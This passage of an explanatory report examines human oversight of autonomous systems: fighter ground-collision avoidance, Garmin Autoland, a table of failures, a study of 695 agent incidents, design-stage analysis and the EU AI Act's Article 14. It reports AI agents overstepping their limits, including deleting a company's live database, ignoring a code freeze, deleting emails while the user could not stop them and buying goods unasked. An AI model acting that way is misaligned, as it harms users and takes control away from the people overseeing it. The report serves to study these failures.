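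3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's introduction to open-source versions for other aircraft, gives two reasons why the system's purpose comes last. If the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, a "recovery" could fly it into the ground, so the system switches itself off. And pilots who are constantly interrupted will switch it off, which leaves them with no protection.

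A less cautious system can save more people if pilots leave it on more often. As an invented example, suppose a fleet would otherwise have 20 of these crashes. A version that reacts early could prevent all 20, but annoyed pilots switch it off on 40 percent of flights, so it prevents 12. A version that waits longer misses one crash in 20, but pilots leave it on for 98 percent of flights, so it prevents between 18 and 19.

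The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes that the system relies on GPS and its terrain database. Under the first rule, a pilot whose navigation fails at night may therefore lose this protection just when disorientation is most likely. But letting software take the controls without knowing where the aircraft is would be worse.

During a recovery, the aircraft acts without the pilot's permission for a few seconds. The autopilot can cancel out the pilot's stick inputs, which matters if a disoriented pilot is pulling the wrong way. But the pilot can end the recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. A separate button lets a pilot who is conscious but disoriented start an automatic recovery.

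### How many pilots it has saved

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s and repeated the count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

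The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about what counts as a save by Auto GCAS. The Safety Center credits the system with three saves in F-22s, including the dive over the Pacific. Lockheed Martin accepts only the one in Alaska, citing a separate Defense Department review. In the third case, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up, and nobody can know whether the pilot would have noticed in time without it.

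There is much less doubt when the pilot was unconscious. In 2016 a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a high-speed turn, and his F-16 dived. As the system rolled the aircraft upright, he woke up and pulled harder. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student, known as Ocho, remembers hearing someone shout "recover, recover" and thinking he was waking up in bed. He took perhaps 30 seconds to get the aircraft under control. A pilot in that state could not have answered a request for approval, even after waking up.

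Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports two similar saves in Nevada, where the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish it. Handing control back to the pilot is easier here than in the handover Bainbridge worried about, because the aircraft is already climbing and the pilot has time to recover.

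Flight tests had suggested the same. Griffin and colleagues, who worked for the system's developers, report that it could prevent every kind of ground collision that F-16s had been in with the landing gear up, without limiting what the aircraft could do.

### The crashes it did not prevent

In 2022, about a third of the Air Force's F-16s still lacked the system. Many older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to update, so Griffin and colleagues had to design an extra digital module for them. The US Navy is only now preparing to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

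On 4 April 2018, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, died in a crash during practice in Nevada. The service's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reports that the pilot flew upside down for about 22 seconds at around 5,600 feet, then began a descending half-loop. Five seconds later the force reached 8.56 g and the pilot lost consciousness for about five seconds. The pilot began to move the controls again roughly one second before impact.

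Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of accident, but the investigators' summary does not mention the system. The second rule would be hard to satisfy in display flying, because pilots deliberately dive at the ground from low heights and an automatic pull-up could endanger aircraft flying close by.

According to the FAA VAIL project's introduction, the F-16 has had no accident of this kind since it received Auto GCAS. The Thunderbirds crash seems to fit that description, so the claim can be true only of aircraft with the system installed and working. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) describes another crash, at night in a Michigan forest. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but a fleet gets that benefit only if every aircraft has it and every pilot leaves it on.

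### How pilots came to trust it

Fighter pilots once resisted the technology, according to the NASA project manager Mark Skoog, whose remark AOPA takes from a NASA article. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what changed test pilots' minds. Their trust depended on three things:

- The system almost never intervened when it didn't need to.
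- It recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, so they could recognise what it was doing.
- Training let them see for themselves that it was reliable.

Test pilots know far more about a new system than most pilots do, so these findings may not apply fully to ordinary squadrons. A team that included several of the same researchers later interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017). Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) examined how military culture and the project's history affected trust.

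Squadrons brief their pilots on what Auto GCAS does, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Pilots therefore decide whether to accept an automatic recovery while they have time to think about it, before take-off rather than in the dive. The first 737 MAX crew to crash, by contrast, had never heard of MCAS.

### Garmin's Autoland

Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, keeps control for much longer. It can choose an airport, fly there and land. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. Two pilots were on board, with no passengers for the system to inform.

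AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes an aircraft that lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Autoland switched on automatically, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They could have flown the aircraft themselves but left Autoland on because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming. The aircraft landed safely.

The system alerted air traffic control to an emergency and announced that it was going to land. But its automated messages also gave the impression that the pilots were incapacitated. The first news reports repeated this, as in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The operator then corrected the reports and blamed the messages, in a statement quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*.

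The mistake did no harm here, because controllers who think nobody is flying will keep other aircraft away. But they also need to know whether anyone on board can answer questions or take over. If the crew had a simple way to report "conscious, letting the system land", everyone would know this.

The landing is good evidence that Autoland works in bad weather, but it doesn't show that the system saved anyone, since the crew might have landed safely by hand. A crew that regularly leaves difficult landings to a machine could also lose the skill to make them, as Bainbridge warned. Auto GCAS doesn't have this problem, because a five-second recovery takes no practice away from a pilot.

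### When an agent should have the last word

The waiting rule from Electric Elves explains why Auto GCAS can act without asking. Waiting does almost no harm while a pull-up is still possible, and the pilot may have information the software lacks, but waiting any longer would be fatal. The best plan is therefore to wait until the last moment when a pull-up is possible and then act at once.

This works because the task is narrow. The system watches for a single danger, which it can calculate from speed, height and a map, and it always responds with the same manoeuvre. The recovery is also short and leaves the pilot free to carry on, and pilots almost never want to hit the ground. The task is harder in slower aircraft. According to the FAA VAIL project's introduction, they can't climb steeply enough, so their software has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

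Open-ended work rarely offers these conditions. The command that destroyed PocketOS's database would have been harmless on a test copy, and there was no map of everything that depended on the live one. The command did its damage as soon as it ran, so a last-moment safeguard would have had to recognise the danger before then. In a hospital, the danger is uncertain. If software treated every patient flagged by the first Epic model, most would be treated for a disease they didn't have. There also isn't always a safe response like a climb, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files can leave them unusable.

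Some parts of such work are narrow enough for a similar system. For example, a separate program could block any command to delete a database that customers had used in the past hour, without judging the agent's whole plan. But it would need to be as restrained as Auto GCAS, because engineers would soon turn it off if it blocked ordinary work.

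## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Auto GCAS pulled a fighter out of a dive over the Pacific with less than six seconds left. Waymo had about five hours after the first traffic lights went dark in San Francisco before a surge overwhelmed its helpers, so more time doesn't guarantee a better result. The table compares the cases on the time available and five other points. It leaves out the laboratory experiments because the researchers set most of these conditions themselves.

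| Case | Who held authority | What the person could see | Time budget | How control passed | Could anyone undo the act? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, Lion Air 610 | Pilots, but MCAS kept retrimming | Alarms and a heavy column, not MCAS | About 9 minutes | Without notice | Yes, by trimming back | Two sensors, one activation, weaker trim, training |
| Patriot, Tornado | Crew | Missile symbol, no IFF reply | About 1 minute | Crew accepted the computer's label | No | RAF sought IFF tests and cockpit warnings |
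| Patriot, F/A-18 | Computer, once launchers were ready | False missile track | Almost none | Order to ready the launchers let it fire | No | Army worked on operator vigilance |
| Report on Chinese ship | Commanders | Standard report, not its origin | Not published | Report went from analyst to planners | Yes, until the boarding | Nothing reported |
| Uber, Tempe | Software, with driver as backup | The road, not the software's confusion | 2 to 4 seconds | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | No | Two-person crews, cameras, better braking |
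| Waymo, Austin | Car, but the helper's answer decided | The scene, remotely | Car could have kept waiting | Car asked, helper answered | No | Nothing reported for this exchange |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Cars, some waiting for helpers | Growing queue | About 5 hours | Cars waited for answers | Stops yes, delays no | Surge alert, blackout marking |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Clinicians | Alerts, seven in eight of them false | Hours | Alert to staff | Late treatment, no | Version 2, adjusted to each hospital |
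| Replit | Lemkin on paper, agent in practice | Only the result | None | Not at all | Yes | Separate databases |
| Kiro | Engineers on paper, agent in practice | Not published | Not published | Agent inherited permissions | Yes, after about 13 hours | Compulsory peer review |
| OpenClaw | Yue on paper, agent in practice | Every command | Minutes | Yue shut down the program | Disputed | More stop phrases |
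| PocketOS | Agent, through a broad token | Nothing | 9 seconds | Not at all | Yes, by the hosting company | 48-hour delay on every route |
| Electric Elves, first version | Agent, after 5 minutes' silence | A question, if near a screen | Minutes | By timer | Usually | Planned handovers |
| Auto GCAS | Pilot, except for a few seconds | Often nothing | Under 6 seconds | Automatically, then back | Yes, pilot can end it | Air Force no longer relied on warnings alone |

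In nearly every failure, a person had the formal right to overrule the agent but lacked the practical ability, though the reason varied. Yue saw every command but could not stop them from her phone. The crew in the Tornado case could have held fire but saw no reason to. Waymo had the time and information to act but did not do so soon enough.

To prevent harm, a person has to notice the trouble, have time to respond and have a control that works. If each of these conditions is met 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three are met only 73 percent of the time. If one is met only half the time, all three cannot be met more than half the time, even if the other two are always met. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it needs nothing from the pilot during the dive.

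Most of the lost data was recovered, but nobody could reverse a crash or a missile strike. Only the OpenClaw case is disputed. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, although Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

The table includes only cases in which the interaction between people and agents mattered, so it cannot show how common such failures are or which kinds it misses.

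### A classification of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from a much larger collection. They used two public lists of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records between them on 17 June 2026. They selected incidents as follows:

1. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records.
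2. They removed 29 duplicates.
3. They checked the remaining 950 against the original news reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

That left 695. To find out what the search had missed, they read a random 280 of the other 2,775 records and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents and found about three-quarters of the relevant ones. None of the 23 required a new category.

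Two of the researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents, and the team revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed. The two then coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the categories and 0.95 for autonomy, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

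The result was 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident could involve several modes, and the average was 1.6.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Nobody can tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
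| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | An error spreads before anyone notices | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
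| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over does not work | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it for support or judgement they once had elsewhere | 49 | 5 |

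All 12 modes occur at both levels but take different forms, as two boundary violations show. A student asked an image editor to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The student could discard the picture, but the journalist's card had already been charged.

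More autonomy also affects people who never chose to use the agent. In one incident, an agent trying out a gym's booking system for its user removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place. That member had no way to see the agent's plan or tell it to stop.

"No timely intervention" is the most lopsided mode, with 54 of its 60 incidents at high autonomy. This makes sense because a user who takes part in every step usually gets a chance to object between steps. One of the six low-autonomy cases was an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. The software wrote and sent the text in a single step, so the user had no chance to object.

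Wang and colleagues warn against reading any of these counts as frequencies. Public records over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news, and rarely include failures that a company catches internally. Nobody knows how often each kind of agent ran. If the 170 low-autonomy boundary violations came from a billion conversations and the other 91 from ten million agent runs, the others would be about 54 times as frequent per use. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

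All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but a mode can still be far rarer or milder at one level. The data therefore do not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reducing autonomy changes the form of failure rather than whether a failure occurs. A company that makes its agent ask before buying eggs may well have fewer problems overall. Low-autonomy incidents also make up 65 percent of the collection, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

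### Whether a more capable agent would have been enough

The cases differ in whether the harm would still have happened if each agent had been much better at its own task but had the same permissions, information, screens and human colleagues. If better agents would have prevented the harm and a change to the interaction would not, the failure was mainly technical. If the harm could easily have happened even with better agents, the failure was mainly interactional. Many failures were mixed, because either change would probably have prevented them.

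Two of the failures were mainly technical. A software defect let Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, and Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Improving how hospital staff respond to alerts does not help when the model fails to issue one.

Three of the failures came mainly from how people and agents interacted. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could already cross intersections where the traffic lights were out, but a policy of asking for confirmation created the queue. At Replit, nothing enforced the code freeze. A better model might have obeyed it, but Zhang and colleagues found that neither greater skill at the task nor extra reasoning did much to stop agents from overstepping. The Kiro failure also belongs in this group if Amazon's account of a misconfigured role is right, though a better agent might have chosen a less drastic repair.

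The rest were mixed:

| Failure | What a better agent could have done | What a better interaction could have provided |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Noticed that the two sensors disagreed | Pilots who knew what was moving the trim |
| Patriot, Tornado | Told a landing jet from a missile | A working link to the battalion |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Avoided the false track | Confirmation from another radar |
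| Report on Chinese ship | Identified the cargo correctly | A second analyst who checked the source |
| Uber, Tempe | Recognised a pedestrian | A second person watching the road |
| Waymo, Austin | Recognised the bus's signals without asking | Two helpers' answers before passing |
| Ignored sepsis alerts | Raised fewer false alarms | A quick way to answer, as in TREWS |
| OpenClaw | Remembered the instruction to wait | A stop button that worked |
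| PocketOS | Checked what it was deleting | A token that did not allow deletion |
| Electric Elves | Judged which meetings mattered | A waiting time that fitted the user's location |

These are judgements, and someone else might classify a case or two differently. For a mixed failure, it is more useful to ask which change is quicker, cheaper and more certain to work. If Railway had offered a token that restricted operations, Crane could have asked for one that afternoon, but Crane could not have built a better language model. For the 737 MAX, by contrast, the best single remedy was to make the software compare its sensors' readings.

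### The argument that these problems are temporary

If better agents could have prevented many of these failures, perhaps companies should concentrate on building them. Agents have improved quickly. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, on which scores rose from about 20 percent in August 2024 to over 90 percent within eighteen months. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, agents rose from 12 percent to 72.6 percent, just above the human score of 72.4. Several of the cases also suggest that better agents would help. Uber's later software braked for the pedestrian in simulation without help from a driver, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

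Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that interaction is a main barrier to wider use. They point out that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written software changes that pass a benchmark. But other factors, such as cost or legal liability, may also be slowing adoption. Three of the four researchers also worked with Wang on the study of 695 incidents, so the two papers don't support this view independently.

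People tend to give better agents more to do and watch them less. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a week and gets one in 100 wrong. Its user checks everything and catches half the errors, so one gets through every two weeks on average. A better agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, so the user gives it 2,000 tasks a week and stops checking. Now two errors get through every week. Each task is five times less likely to end in an uncaught error, but the total number of uncaught errors has quadrupled.

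The errors that remain may also be harder to catch, because a system's good record can become a reason not to supervise it. A Tesla driver who died in 2016 had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

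Some information is also unavailable to even a very skilled agent. For example, it cannot tell from the files on a server that the owner has just changed their mind. Mirsky and colleagues argue that fluent conversation does not by itself establish shared understanding or what an agent is allowed to do. They add that passing a problem to a person does not help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

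Wang and colleagues go further and say that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how a company sets it up. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have given the journalist a list instead of buying a dozen eggs. The argument is convincing, but it is based on comparing incidents, not on a controlled test. Wang and colleagues propose such a test, which would keep the model and task fixed while varying the setup. Srinivasan and colleagues did something close to this with teams of only AI agents, and found that naming a safety lead, without changing the model, raised the share of sepsis cases caught.

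Better agents will therefore probably eliminate many specific failures, especially in narrow tasks with a clear right answer. They are much less likely to eliminate the need for permissions, working stop controls and a way to undo mistakes, because people will keep giving them larger jobs.

### How to look for failures before deployment

A team does not have to wait for an accident to find a weak exchange between a person and an agent. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe how to search for one at the design stage. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point in a project.) Their method has five steps:

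1. Draw a chart of the task with a separate lane for each person and machine. Each lane shows a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one lane to another.
3. Go through a general list of ways in which each exchange could fail.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

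For information that passes from machine to person, the general list asks about both sides. Does the person intend to use the output as the designer meant it, or to ignore it, over-rely on it or abuse it? About the machine, there are six questions:

- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
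- Stability: can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report how confident it is?
- Robustness: does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the limits of what its designers planned for?

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air traffic control system. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing, and an AI recommends where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft whose pilot had declared a fuel emergency.

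One exchange on the chart occurs when the controller sees the recommended sequence. In the analysis, this could fail in three ways: the sequence keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long. Tracing the second failure forward shows that the controller loses time and gets no benefit from the AI. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Tracing the same failure backward leads to two possible causes: unusual data near the limits of the design, and a sequence that reacts too strongly to small changes.

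Hysteresis is a standard remedy for the second cause. Suppose the AI moves an aircraft to the front whenever its estimated spare fuel falls below 20 minutes. If the estimate wavers between 19 and 21, the order keeps flipping. With hysteresis, the aircraft might move forward only below 18 minutes and back only above 22, so the same wavering would not change the order. Larwood and colleagues also suggest training, a warning when the data approach the limits of the design, and monitoring for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of recommendations.

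A small team could do a simpler version in an afternoon. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, part of the result might look like this:

| Exchange | How it can fail | Effect | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks a manager to approve a payment | Manager is on holiday | Supplier goes unpaid | Ask a deputy after one day |
| Manager reads the request | It does not show that the bank details are new | Manager approves a payment to a fraudster | Put changed details at the top |
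| Manager orders the agent to stop | The bank already has the payment | The order has no effect | Hold every payment for two hours |

The last row is the most important to include. The air traffic control example deals mostly with information going from machine to person, whereas OpenClaw failed when an order went from person to machine. A team should also write the time budget beside each exchange. Wang and colleagues suggest further questions for each new feature, such as what limits the user can set before it starts and which permissions it keeps for the next task.

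Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method but do not test it. They report no comparison with ordinary safety analysis, so it is unclear whether the method would find more failures or just produce longer lists. They also leave the fifth step, tracing the effects, largely to the analyst. In hindsight, a chart of PocketOS should have included an unrelated token, but a team drawing the chart beforehand might not have known the token was there.

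General guidelines can help a team notice what its chart leaves out. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24, based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. Some are for the agent, and others for its human teammates, the team's designer or the wider organisation. One recommends regular audits, which would catch tokens and habits that appear after launch. Ten more experts thought the guidelines could help prevent failures, though this is their opinion rather than the result of a trial with working teams.

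### What the EU's oversight rule would have changed

The European Union will make part of this work compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

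Even if every case in the table had happened in the EU after those dates, Article 14 would directly cover very few of them:

- The Patriot batteries and the report on the Chinese ship would be exempt. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists. For products in that part of the annex, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows that only a few other articles of the Act apply directly. Vehicle rules should eventually include similar requirements.
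- The 737 MAX would fall outside too, because the annex, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes civil aviation only where it concerns unmanned aircraft. MCAS also followed a fixed rule and might not count as AI at all. But the 2026 amendment requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements into account.
- The coding and email agents would probably not count as high-risk, since neither task is on the list of sensitive uses.
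- A sepsis system could qualify as a medical device if it needs an outside safety assessment. It is the clearest candidate in the table.

The requirement is still worth testing against the other cases because lawmakers may copy it elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

People who work with an autonomous agent must understand its abilities and limits and be able to monitor it. That requirement would have ruled out Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the manual. They must also be able to interpret the agent's output correctly, which readers of the report on the Chinese ship could hardly do without knowing that a chatbot had produced the central claim.

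The requirement that they remain aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because awareness does little by itself. Uber's driver broke a clear rule despite training, and the warnings that Bo and colleagues tested did not generally make people better at judging AI advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The division matters because even when a provider writes a good warning, the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has.

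The people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. The Tornado crew could have disregarded the missile symbol, but nothing on their screen gave them a reason to. Finally, they must be able to halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters because stopping a system may not remove the danger. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS but still had a badly trimmed aircraft, and a stationary Waymo car is not in a safe state if it is blocking an ambulance.

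Article 14 does not say how much time a person must have. Even with a perfect stop button, PocketOS's agent would still have deleted the database in nine seconds. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) argues that meaningful control depends on when a decision falls and how long people have to think about it, as well as on who makes it. A regulator could reasonably read "effectively" in Article 14 this way, but the text does not require it.

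It does not require approval for every action either, which is sensible. Auto GCAS would probably comply if military systems were covered, since pilots learn what it does and can end a recovery. If the system had been required to wait for consent, pilots who were unconscious would have died.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the separate problem of checking compliance. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists. To find out whether people can use it, a provider would have to cause a failure with all its accompanying alarms and count how many ordinary trained users step in before the time budget runs out. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms, and the delayed EU standards could require providers to include them.
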